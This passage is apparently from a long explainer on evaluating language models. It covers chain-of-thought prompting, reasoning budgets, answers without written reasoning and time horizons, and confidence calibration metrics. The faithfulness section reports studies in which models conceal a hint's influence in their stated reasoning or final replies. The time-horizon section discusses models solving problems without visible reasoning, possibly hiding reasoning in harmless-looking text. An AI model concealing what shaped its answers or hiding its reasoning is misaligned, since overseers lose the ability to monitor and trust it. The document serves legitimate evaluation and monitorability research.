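|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushkin and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 67.3 | 81.4 |
| Pushkin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K | 88.6 | 90.9 |
| Preet and colleagues | 8 models without reasoning | 10 multiple-choice datasets | 48.3 | 52.7 |
| Preet and colleagues | 4 reasoning models | 10 multiple-choice datasets | 70.8 | 70.7 |
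| Salah and Muneer | Grok-4.1, reasoning on | 39 olympiad-level problems | 55.8 | 54.5 |
| Ge and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | MATH | 42.3 | 75.6 |
| Ge and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | AIME 2024 | 10.0 | 13.3 |
| Ge and colleagues | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | AIME 2024 | 36.7 | 3.3 |

The model and the task explain part of the disagreement. Preet and colleagues used multiple-choice questions from many fields, including medicine and industrial sensors, where Sprague and colleagues' results would predict small gains. The models that Ge and colleagues tested were smaller and older than Grok-4.1. But the main reason is probably Ge and colleagues' low baseline. With their bare prompt, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B solved 10% of the AIME 2024 problems, whereas *DeepSeek-R1* reports 72.6% for the same model. Their best prompt for it, which included one worked solution, reached 56.7%.

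Two of Ge and colleagues' choices may have produced this low baseline. They set the temperature to zero (greedy decoding), although DeepSeek had found that this makes models with long outputs repeat themselves more. They also used a template that put "Question:" before the problem and "Answer:" after it. Kojima and colleagues' plain baseline prompt in 2022 ended similarly, and it elicited immediate answers. Temperature is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Preet and colleagues' reasoning models did well at the same setting.

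How often the models checked their own work supports the same conclusion. Ge and colleagues counted remarks such as "Wait, let's check". With the bare prompt, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B made an average of 414 per problem on AIME 2024, which suggests that it was often stuck in a loop. The instruction reduced the average to about 8, but the model solved only four of the 30 problems, up from three, so most of the replies that no longer looped still ended in a wrong answer.

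On MATH, the same model averaged only about 7 self-checks with the bare prompt, and the instruction raised accuracy by 33 points. Too little reasoning may have been the problem here, since Ge and colleagues found that many replies to the bare prompt contained fewer than 30 tokens of reasoning. Their result shows that the instruction can help when a prompt fails to start a reasoning model's usual reasoning, but not that it helps when the evaluator has set up the model as its developer advises.

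R1-Distill-Llama-8B provides a partial check, because the template for the Llama-based models used "User:" and "Assistant:" instead. With the bare prompt, this model solved eleven of the 30 problems (36.7%), much closer to the 50.4% that DeepSeek reports. With the instruction, it solved one. The different base model could also account for this, and 30 problems is a small sample, but a drop of ten is hard to attribute to chance.

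DeepSeek still recommends that evaluators ask R1 to reason step by step on mathematics problems and put its final answer in a box, at a temperature between 0.5 and 0.7, according to NVIDIA's documentation page *deepseek-ai / deepseek-r1*. The box makes the answer easier to extract, so evaluators have a reason to use this prompt even if it adds nothing to the reasoning.

### The instruction and the reasoning budget

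With many current models, an evaluator can also switch the reasoning mode on or off and set a reasoning budget, the number of tokens the model may use for reasoning. These settings can affect results far more than the wording of the prompt. In Salah and Muneer's tests, Grok-4.1 succeeded in 23 of 312 attempts with reasoning off and 172 of 312 with it on.

Preet and colleagues made the same comparison on their multiple-choice questions. They checked the logs to see whether the models stopped reasoning when asked to, and found that GPT-5 still reasoned on 18.2% of the questions. In the two models that did stop, switching reasoning on raised accuracy from 61.2% to 73.9% for GPT-5.4 and from 68.1% to 70.2% for Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers did not try a step-by-step instruction on either model with reasoning off. Such an instruction might have produced some of GPT-5.4's 12.7-point gain.

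Budget size mattered much less. Raising it from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens added between 0.5 and 2.1 points for the four models tested. On average, the models used only 7% to 20% of the larger budget, and a limit has no effect on reasoning that ends before it. At the smaller budget, Claude Sonnet 4 used an average of 406 tokens per question and scored the same as it had with none.

A token limit matters when replies are long enough to hit it. Ge and colleagues allowed 2,048 tokens per reply on their easier benchmarks, while DeepSeek allows 32,768 in its own tests. The smallest distilled model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 5.7% on GSM8K with the bare prompt. DeepSeek reports 83.9% for it on the harder MATH-500, so the low score can hardly reflect its ability at school arithmetic. The limit may have cut off many replies before they reached an answer. If so, the step-by-step instruction helped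 partly by making replies short enough to finish.

Training partly explains why reasoning can run so long. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) points out that the usual training methods reward a correct answer regardless of its length, so a model has no incentive to stop once it has found one.

Longer reasoning can lower accuracy on easy tasks. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested models on operations with single characters, such as finding the longest string in a list. With one worked example in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B scored 89.9% with reasoning off and 81.9% with it on. The paper suggests that reasoning makes the form of the answer more variable on tasks the model can already do. If so, some of the loss would come from formatting rather than worse reasoning, but the scores alone are not enough to confirm this. Turning reasoning on made no difference for Gemma4-31B.

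### What the written reasoning shows

Written steps look like a record of how the model reached its answer. Researchers call them faithful if they include the factors that influenced the answer. In a common test, researchers add a hint to a question and look for cases where it changes the model's answer. The hint influenced those answers, so faithful steps should mention it.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights, ranging from 7 to 685 billion parameters. He used 300 questions from MMLU and the 198 in GPQA Diamond, all with four options. Each model answered every question without a hint and with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 replies. Some hints presented an answer as the user's own suggestion, and others placed it in metadata or in information that the model should not have had. The hints influenced 10,276 answers,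 about 29% of those given with a hint. A program that searched for typical phrases, backed by a panel of three language models, then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint.

When a hint influenced an answer, the models acknowledged it at rates ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model family and training method predicted the rate better than size did. The models acknowledged 53.9% of the influential suggestions from users, but only 35.5% of the "consistency" hints. Young set out to extend an earlier study by Chen and colleagues, which found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

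Young also searched for keywords separately in the reasoning and in the final reply. About 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, against 28.6% of the final replies. He takes this as a sign that models recognize the hint's influence and suppress mention of it in the final reply. A simpler explanation is that the final reply is a short summary that leaves out most of the reasoning. Either way, someone who reads only the final reply will usually not learn about the hint.

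These percentages depend heavily on how the test is done. When Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 points. For hints phrased as a user's suggestion, two of the methods agreed hardly more often than chance. The multiple-choice format is another weakness, because an unsure model may change its answer for a reason unrelated to the hint, and with four options it will land on the hinted one fairly often. The model would then be right to leave the hint out of its reasoning. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using open-ended questions that the model first answered correctly, with hints that point to a wrong answer.

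Where a hint appears also affects whether a model discloses its influence. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, gave 15 models questions on which they could adapt their opinion to the user's, such as a county board's vote on resettling refugees. Information about the user's views appeared, in the same words, either in the user's message or in the result of a software tool, such as one that retrieves emails. When the answer followed the user's views, all 15 models were more likely to state a decision to adapt it if the information had been in the message, with gaps of 8 to 77 points. A test with hints in the question may therefore overstate how often a model discloses such influence when it works with emails and documents.

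Hint tests also concentrate on cases where the model has little need for written steps, because it can adopt a suggested answer without working anything out. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews evidence that reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. It also cites work showing that models often keep writing long after settling on an answer. This fits the account of serial computation. A model that cannot evaluate (17 × 24 − 138) ÷ 6 in one pass has to use the 408 it wrote for 17 × 24, whereas its comments on a hinted multiple-choice question may not affect the answer.

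An evaluator can test this more directly by editing the reasoning. Young describes experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut short the reasoning of Claude models or inserted mistakes into it. The effect on the answer varied considerably between tasks. In the sum above, the evaluator could replace 408 with 414 and let the model continue. A final answer of 46 would show that the model had used the written number. An answer of 45 would be harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored its written steps or noticed and corrected the mistake.

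## Testing models without written reasoning

An evaluator can also use the answer-at-once prompt on its own to measure how much a model can work out before it writes anything. Without written steps, the model's number of layers limits how many sequential steps of computation it can use to reach an answer. The score therefore reflects how much the model can compute within that limit, plus any answers it remembers from training.

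The palindrome problem comes from a test of this kind. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 for immediate answers to 907 competition problems. The model got the palindrome problem wrong even when the prompt stated it five times, but it correctly counted the ways to handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs. The octopus problem may be easier because it has a standard formula, 7 × 5 × 3 × 1 = 105, and has no exceptions to account for.

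### Repeated problems and filler text

Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, built two datasets. Gen-Arithmetic has 3,000 computer-generated expressions, each with five to seven operations on integers from −99 to 99. Easy-Comp-Math contains the 907 competition problems. About 600 are from MATHCOUNTS, a US competition for middle schools, about 250 are from Hungarian high-school competitions, and about 40 are from HMMT, a harder US competition.

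Each prompt began with ten solved problems from the same dataset, formatted as earlier turns in which the user posed a problem and the model gave only the answer. Greenblatt instructed the model to answer immediately with "just the number". For Anthropic's models, he also began the reply with "Answer:" and had the model continue from there. Other companies' models did not allow this, so he put "Answer:" at the end of the user's message. That is a weaker constraint, and an instruction alone may not be enough, as Preet and colleagues found with GPT-5.

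Greenblatt then gave the models more to read before they answered. In some prompts he repeated the problem, up to 40 times. In others he added irrelevant filler text, usually a count from 1 to some number *N*. The table shows percentage accuracy on the competition problems with the problem stated once, with five copies of it, and with a count to 300.

| Model | Problem once | Five copies | *p* | Count to 300 | *p* |
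|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2 | 51.2 | <0.0001 | 51.0 | <0.0001 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.4 | 46.9 | <0.0001 | 46.1 | <0.0001 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37.0 | 42.3 | <0.0001 | 44.0 | <0.0001 |
| Qwen3-235B | 31.6 | 35.8 | <0.0001 | 32.7 | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.2 | 29.8 | 0.14 | 30.4 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0 | 31.0 | 0.0004 | 29.1 | 0.05 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.5 | 25.6 | 0.28 | 24.8 | 0.74 |
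| GPT-5.1 | 20.9 | 20.3 | 0.53 | 20.4 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 19.2 | 19.1 | 0.90 | 18.4 | 0.35 |

The *p*-values come from paired t-tests, which compare results problem by problem rather than comparing two overall scores. A *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the addition had no effect. Pairing makes the test much more sensitive here because a model mostly solves the same problems in both conditions. For Opus 4.5, the size of the gain and its *p*-value imply that five copies changed the outcome on about 120 of the 907 problems, roughly 86 from wrong to right and 32 from right to wrong.

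Several models did not measurably gain from either addition, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The oldest model that did was Claude Opus 3, which improved from 19.2% to 21.9% with five copies (*p* = 0.016). Greenblatt suspects that models can use repeated problems only above a fairly sharp threshold of capability. The starting score is only a rough guide to that threshold, since Claude Sonnet 3.5 and GPT-5.1 both started at 20.9%, but five copies raised Sonnet 3.5 to 26.1% and did not measurably help GPT-5.1. Greenblatt ran 72 of these comparisons across the two datasets, so three or four would probably have fallen below *p* = 0.05 by chance, and DeepSeek-V3's *p* = 0.03 is weak evidence of a gain. The strongest models' gains are far too clear to be due to chance.

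Gains were larger on the arithmetic problems. Ten copies raised Opus 4.5's score from 46.8% to 59.8% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 53.2% to 68.3%. Most of the benefit came from the first few copies, and very long filler lowered scores. On the competition problems, Opus 4 scored 44.0% with a count to 300 but 40.6% with a count to 3,000. Many competition problems also require arithmetic, so Greenblatt could not tell whether the extra text helped with anything besides arithmetic.

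One reader suggested that the prompt's wording might have caused the improvement, since it included the explanation that the filler would "give you extra space to process the problem". Greenblatt tested this on Opus 4.5, which scored 50.4% without the explanation. It scored 51.1% when the numbers were described as distractors, the same as with the original wording. When filler was mentioned but not included, it scored 45.8%, close to the 45.2% it scored without any mention of filler. Rows of dots and dummy Latin text worked about as well as counting. So the improvement came from the filler tokens rather than the wording, at least for this model.

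### How extra tokens can help

A transformer does calculations at the tokens it reads as well as the tokens it writes. Each filler token after the problem gets its own pass through the layers, which the model can use to work on the problem. But the evaluator fixed the filler in advance, so it cannot carry a result back to the first layer as a written step can. It only lets the model do more calculations in parallel. In 17 × 24 + 35 × 23, for example, the model could work out one product at one filler token and the other at another. Filler might help even with a sequential problem, because a step such as 17 × 24 can be split into 17 × 20 and 17 × 4, which can be calculated in parallel.

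Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found direct evidence that models calculate at filler tokens. They gave DeepSeek-V3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 problems such as adding the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, followed by filler tokens (dots or a count). They translated the model's activations at each filler token into the words or numbers those activations most resembled. The first atomic number tended to appear at early filler tokens and the second at later ones. When the model answered correctly, the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When it answered wrongly, both atomic numbers usually still appeared but the sum did not.

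To check that the answer depended on these activations, Brauer and colleagues copied them from one problem into another. In a simpler task with one fact and one addition, copying the activations at 100 dots made the model give the other problem's answer 13% of the time. Filler placed before the question did not help, as expected, because a model that processes text from left to right cannot use it to work on a question that comes later.

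Their results also show that the effect of filler depends on the task. Filler raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 31.1% to 61.0% on small systems of equations, but only from 16.7% to 18.0% on Greenblatt's arithmetic problems (*p* = 0.34). A model that gains nothing from filler on one dataset may still benefit from it on another.

Repeating the problem can also help because a model processes the start of a problem without access to the end, which may show which details matter. When it processes the second copy, it has the whole problem in context. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, gave Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite a list of 50 names and then asked for the 25th. Repeating the prompt raised accuracy from 21.3% to 97.3%. Across seven models and a range of benchmarks, repetition significantly improved results in 47 of 70 tests and significantly worsened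 them in none, although the significance threshold was a lenient *p* < 0.1.

Leviathan and colleagues also padded prompts with full stops to match the length of the repeated prompts, which did not help. Their models were from early 2025 or before, and the prompt told them to ignore the full stops. Repetition therefore seems to have helped these models by letting them process the problem again. A failure on a single copy of the problem may partly reflect the order of the text, so an evaluator measuring the most a model can do should try several copies.

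The kind of filler also matters. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) tested six kinds, such as spaces and full stops, and found gains of up to 12.4 points on multiple-choice questions. Smaller models gained the most, the reverse of Greenblatt's pattern, and large numbers of a special padding token severely lowered accuracy for most models. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), filler made of animal names lowered a model's accuracy on multiplication from 90.6% to nearly zero, partly because the model stopped answering in the short format of its ten worked examples. Something similar may have happened to Gemini 3 Pro in Greenblatt's arithmetic test, where a count to 100 used as filler cut its accuracy from 53.2% to 31.8%.

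### The 50% time horizon

Gains in accuracy are hard to compare between models that start at different levels. With five copies, Sonnet 3.5 gained 5.2 points and Opus 4.5 gained 6.0. Relative to their starting scores, however, Sonnet 3.5 improved by 25% and Opus 4.5 by only 13%. Greenblatt therefore converted the scores into time horizons.

A model's 50% time horizon is the time people typically need for problems the model solves half the time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, popularised the measure with tests that allow written reasoning. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes about 230 tasks, each with a measured or estimated human completion time. A model typically attempts each task eight times.

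The calculation assumes that the chance of success falls along an S-shaped (logistic) curve as the human solving time *t* grows:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(*a* − *b* log₂ *t*)))

The evaluator chooses the values of *a* and *b* that make the observed successes and failures most likely. The chance of success is 50% when *a* − *b* log₂ *t* = 0, so the horizon is 2 to the power *a*/*b*.

Suppose a model tries 400 problems, 100 for each of four human solving times. It solves 77 of the one-minute problems, 60 of the two-minute, 40 of the four-minute and 23 of the eight-minute. The best fit is about *a* = 1.21 and *b* = 0.81, so *a*/*b* is 1.5 and the horizon is 2^1.5, or about 2.8 minutes. The model is far from reliable at 2.8 minutes, since on the same curve it reaches 80% success only on problems that take people about 50 seconds.

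Given five copies of each problem, Opus 4.5 solved about half of the competition problems estimated to take three to four minutes, so its horizon on this dataset was roughly that long. Greenblatt found that repetition lengthened the horizon by about 0.4 doublings, a factor of 1.3, in the models that could benefit from it. Measured in doublings, the gain was about the same for weaker and stronger models.

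### A horizon of three minutes

Greenblatt's horizons covered only mathematics. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould, Woodruff, Greenblatt and others at Redwood Research and elsewhere, 2026) extended the method to 43 benchmarks, which included mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and the use of software tools. The 14 models ranged from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026). To stop the models from reasoning in writing, the researchers wrote a separate prompt for each benchmark and restricted the output format.

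The researchers measured each question's difficulty both by the average time a person needs with a calculator, pencil and paper and by the number of reasoning tokens that OpenAI's o3-mini needed. o3-mini tried each question eight times, and the researchers counted the tokens in its shortest successful attempt. They dropped questions that o3-mini never solved, and report that models without written reasoning rarely solved them either.

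GPT-5.5's horizon was about three minutes of human time, or about 1,500 of o3-mini's reasoning tokens. The horizon in human time had doubled every 373 days, with a 95% interval of 167 to 691 days, which corresponds to growth of about 1.4-fold to 4.5-fold a year. The token horizon had doubled every 437 days, with a narrower interval of 341 to 571 days, but this interval leaves out uncertainty in the token counts.

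To obtain the intervals, Ward and colleagues repeated the calculation 10,000 times, each time with a new random sample of benchmarks, questions and attempts. They also varied the human times to allow for errors. The doubling time changed little when they left out any one model, and it ranged from 246 to 387 days across subject areas. However, the main analysis used mostly short-answer tasks, only one of which took people longer than half an hour. With so little data on long problems, the extrapolation to a horizon of about 25 minutes by 2030 is quite speculative.

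Progress has been about twice as fast with written reasoning. Ward and colleagues cite a doubling time of 182 days from METR's work on software tasks. The two trends were similar until GPT-4 and then separated, probably because most later improvement came from written reasoning. The two trends are also based on different tasks, so part of the gap may come from the choice of benchmarks.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links such gains to some changes in architecture and to lower perplexity, meaning the model predicts text better before any later training.

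Ward and colleagues call their estimate a lower bound on what models can work out without writing out their reasoning. Reasoning models rarely have to give such short answers in training, so the format may lower their scores, and better prompts might raise them. Greenblatt's gains from repetition show how much a prompt can affect scores. A model might also learn to hide reasoning in text that looks harmless, which a test of immediate answers would miss. Ward and colleagues' study measures what models can do and doesn't imply that they hide their reasoning.

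The bound is less reliable as a measure of reasoning alone, because some of the questions ask for facts. A model that knows a fact gets credit for the minutes a person would spend working it out or trying to remember it. Ward and colleagues acknowledge this but think the many reasoning questions keep the overall figure meaningful.

An alternative is to examine the model's architecture. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* builds on a proposal by Brown-Cohen and colleagues to measure the longest chain of computation that does not pass through readable text. For a standard transformer, the length of this chain depends mainly on the number of layers. That length limits how many steps, each depending on the one before, a model could perform without writing, whereas the time horizon measures how much the model has learned to do within that limit.

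### Solving times estimated by a model

A time horizon is only as accurate as the human solving times used to calculate it, and timing people on thousands of questions is expensive. Greenblatt instead had Opus 4.5 estimate the times, allowing it about 4,000 tokens of reasoning. He asked how many minutes a problem would take a typical AIME qualifier, a student who did well enough in earlier rounds to enter that competition. In the same prompt, he asked for a difficulty rating from 1 (easy grade-school mathematics) to 10 (harder than the hardest AIME problem). Ward and colleagues used measured times for some benchmarks and ran small trials with people for others. For the rest, they gave Claude Opus 4.7 examples of real human times and asked it for estimates.

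If the rater doubles every solving time, every model's horizon also doubles, but the growth rate stays the same. Compressing the scale is worse because it changes the growth rate. Suppose one problem takes people four times as long as another, but the rater estimates that it takes only twice as long. A true fourfold increase in the horizon would then look like a twofold increase, and the estimated doubling time would be twice as long as it should be.

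The rater may also estimate how hard a problem is for itself rather than for a person. Greenblatt used Opus 4.5 both to rate the problems and to answer them. If a calculation with many steps makes the model more likely to fail and also leads it to estimate a longer time, its success rate will fall more steadily with the estimated times than with real human times. How accurately models rate difficulty has to be tested separately, and a model could rank problems correctly but still get the number of minutes wrong.

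Ward and colleagues checked the effect of the estimates by using only questions with measured human times. The doubling time was similar, at 349 days, but the interval widened to between 166 and 1,883 days. The estimates therefore don't seem to have created the trend, though much of the apparent precision depends on them. Similarly, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

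### A check for memorised answers

Greenblatt also used the difficulty ratings to look for memorised problems. A model should do worse on harder problems unless it has memorised the answers. He first tried the MATH benchmark and past problems from AIME and its qualifying competition, the AMC. Opus 4.5 answered 80% to 90% of these correctly without written reasoning, and its success rate had no apparent relation to difficulty. He concluded that the model had probably seen many of the answers in training, so he assembled Easy-Comp-Math from less familiar sources.

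Noise in the ratings is unlikely to explain the flat relation, because the same rater's estimates predicted success on Easy-Comp-Math, where accuracy fell smoothly as difficulty rose. It is also unlikely that nearly all the problems were easy for the model. It gets only 45% of mostly easier problems right, so it probably isn't solving 80% or more of AIME problems by calculation.

A success rate that falls as problems get harder is only weak evidence that a model hasn't memorised answers from the dataset. Suppose a model has memorised 20% of the answers at every level of difficulty and calculates the rest, getting 90% of those right on easy problems and 10% on hard ones. It would solve 92% of the easy problems and 28% of the hard ones. Its success rate would still fall steeply with difficulty, even though more than two-thirds of its correct answers on hard problems came from memory. The check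 can therefore detect widespread memorisation but easily misses a moderate amount.

Greenblatt thinks most of the Easy-Comp-Math problems were in the training data, though probably without the answers beside them. The best independent check is the set of about 40 HMMT problems that appeared after Opus 4.5's training data ended. At a given difficulty, the model's success rate on these was not very different from its rate on the older problems. This makes widespread memorisation unlikely, but about 40 problems are too few to rule out a smaller effect.

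## How confidence ratings are requested and scored

Greenblatt asked a model how long problems would take people, but evaluators more often ask how likely the model's own answer is to be right. The reply is the model's stated confidence, which many papers call verbalized confidence. The results depend on how the evaluator asks for ratings and scores them. Some combinations make the ratings look informative about the model's mistakes when they contain almost no information about them.

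### Forms of request

Evaluators most often ask the model for a number. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) used wordings such as "Provide the probability that your answer is correct", followed by a range (0 to 1, 0 to 10 or 0% to 100%) and an instruction to write nothing else.

The model can also choose a verbal label. Xia and colleagues offered 13 expressions, from "Almost No Chance" to "Almost Certain". An evaluator has to convert such labels to numbers before scoring them. Xia and colleagues used published figures for how people understand the words, so "About Even" became 0.5, "Likely" became 0.7 and "Almost Certain" became 0.95. This conversion affects the results because the model can never claim more than 95% confidence.

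Evaluators can also request several guesses with a probability for each. For the palindrome problem, a model might give 8 a probability of 70%, 9 a probability of 25% and 10 a probability of 5%. The probabilities of different answers cannot add up to more than 100%, so a model that gives 9 a substantial probability has to lower its rating for 8. A model asked for only one answer and one rating doesn't have to make this comparison.

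The last form is a bet, in which the model chooses between answering and passing under stated penalties. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, offered 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass. If the chance of being right is *p*, answering earns *p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 2 points on average, which is better than passing only when *p* is above 2/3. In general, a penalty of *k* points puts the threshold at *k* ÷ (*k* + 1), so with a penalty of 9, answering is better only above 90%. A single bet shows only whether the model's confidence is above or below the threshold, and only if the model chooses the option with the higher expected score.

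Most of these forms go back to four papers from 2022 and 2023. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues showed a model its own proposed answer, asked whether it was true, and used the probability the model assigned to "True" as its confidence. This requires token probabilities, which many companies do not provide for their models. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), Lin, Hilton and Evans instead fine-tuned GPT-3 to write its confidence as part of its reply.

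In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Tian and colleagues found that chat models could state their confidence as a probability without being fine-tuned to do so. These stated probabilities were often better calibrated than the models' token probabilities, perhaps because training on human feedback had distorted the token probabilities. They also tried asking for verbal labels and for several guesses. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023), however, Xiong and colleagues found that the models they tested were usually overconfident, and that most of the ratings were multiples of five between 80% and 100%.

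### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right, and three raters state how likely each answer is to be right. Rater A says 60% every time. Rater B says 90% for 50 of the answers, of which 45 are right, and 30% for the other 50, of which 15 are right. Rater C divides the answers into the same two groups but says 100% for the better group and 80% for the worse one.

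Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right at that confidence. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator puts answers with similar confidence into groups, often called bins, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₖ ÷ *N*) × |*a*ₖ − *c*ₖ|

Here *n*ₖ is the number of answers in group *k*, *N* is the total number of answers, *a*ₖ is the share of the group's answers that are right and *c*ₖ is the group's average confidence. Raters A and B both have an ECE of 0. Rater C's confidence is 10 points too high on half of the answers and 50 points too high on the other half, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.30.

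Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. AUROC measures it as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones form 2,400 right-wrong pairs. In Rater B's ratings, the right answer has the higher rating in 45 × 35 = 1,575 pairs, and the ratings tie in 45 × 5 + 15 × 35 = 750. The AUROC is (1,575 + 375) ÷ 2,400, or 0.81. Rater C has the same AUROC because AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings. Rater A gives every answer the same rating, so every pair ties and the AUROC is 0.5, the value expected from guessing.

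The Brier score combines the two properties. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Rater A's score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Ghosh and colleagues use a decomposition that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973, which splits the score into reliability, resolution and uncertainty:

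Brier = Σ (*n*ₖ ÷ *N*)(*c*ₖ − *a*ₖ)² − Σ (*n*ₖ ÷ *N*)(*a*ₖ − *a*)² + *a*(1 − *a*)

Here *a* is the overall accuracy. The first term, reliability, is a calibration error with squared gaps, so a low value is good despite its name. Resolution, which the formula subtracts, is large when accuracy differs greatly between the groups. Uncertainty depends only on how many answers are right. The formula is exact when all the answers in a group have the same rating.

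| Rater | Ratings | ECE | AUROC | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% for all | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| B | 90% and 30% | 0 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| C | 100% and 80% | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Rater C has the worst Brier score, but someone who has time to check only half of the answers would learn more from Rater C than from Rater A. Rater C's ratings are also easy to correct. An evaluator who knows from earlier questions how often answers with each rating were right can replace 100% with 90% and 80% with 30%, which gives Rater B's ratings. This can't help Rater A, who gives every answer the same rating.

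*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a constant rating like Rater A's to argue that calibration alone is an insufficient test. It also points out that calibration depends on both the rating method and the set of questions. If the model got only 30 of its next 100 questions right and Rater A kept giving 60%, Rater A's ECE would rise from 0 to 0.30. Rater B would stay calibrated if the new set differed only in having more of the harder questions and the model still got 30% of those right.

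AUROC also has a weakness, because a high value on questions of mixed difficulty may mean only that the model recognizes hard questions, not that it can tell whether a particular answer is right. Xia and colleagues simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty, with ten answers to each, and rated every answer by the difficulty of its question alone. Right and wrong answers to the same question therefore received the same rating, yet the AUROC was 0.83 and the ECE was 0.01.

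### Confidence on Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 2,500 difficult academic questions written by nearly 1,000 experts, and makes stated confidence part of the standard test. The prompt tells the model to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence rating between 0% and 100%. A second model, o3-mini, then extracts the answer and the rating and compares the answer with the correct one. If the reply contains no rating, o3-mini records a confidence of 100%.

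The score is a root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, which is the square root of the average squared gap across bins. Large gaps therefore count for more than they do in ECE. If each bin contains a single rating, the RMS error equals the square root of the reliability term. Rater C's RMS error would be √0.13, or 36%.

Other benchmarks have adopted the measure with different bins. *AssertBench* (2025) sorts answers by confidence and cuts the list into bins of 50. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) applies the measure to 398 challenges in theoretical computer science, where models write proofs and an answer counts as right if a verifier accepts the proof. This benchmark uses the same software with a bin setting of 40. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* describes 20 bins of equal width.

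Sorting ratings into bins of equal size can distort the measured calibration error when many ratings are the same. Suppose an evaluator divides Rater A's 100 identical ratings into two bins of 50, and the results file lists the 60 right answers first. The first bin will be 100% right and the second 20% right. Both are 40 points from the stated 60%, so a perfectly calibrated rater gets an error of 40%. Real files are unlikely to be in this order, but identical ratings are very common.

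When the benchmark appeared, models got less than 10% of the questions right and had calibration errors above 80%. On Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard in November 2026, the most accurate model scored 54.8% with a calibration error of 39%. The runner-up scored 46.5% and had the lowest calibration error on the leaderboard, 20%. The table shows some of the other models. Its last column is the share of wrong answers, which is also the calibration error a model would have if it always claimed 100% confidence.

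| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) | Error if it always claimed 100% (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4 | 51 | 54 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3 | 38 | 56 |
| Muse Spark | 40.6 | 50 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2 | 47 | 64 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4 | 67 | 76 |
| o3 (high effort) | 20.3 | 34 | 80 |
| Nova Pro | 4.4 | 80 | 96 |

Part of the fall in calibration error since 2025 comes from higher accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's error is much lower than Nova Pro's, but only 3 points lower than it would have been with a confidence rating of 100% on every answer.

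A model can also lower its error by giving lower ratings overall. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examined why o3 had an error of 34% when its predecessor o1 had 83%. o1 gave high ratings on most questions, averaging 93%. o3's ratings averaged 55% and were spread almost evenly over the whole scale. When Han and colleagues replaced o3's ratings with random numbers from 0 to 100, the error rose only to 36%. Their plot of o3's accuracy against its confidence also showed no clear relation. The improvement is therefore not evidence that o3's ratings distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones.

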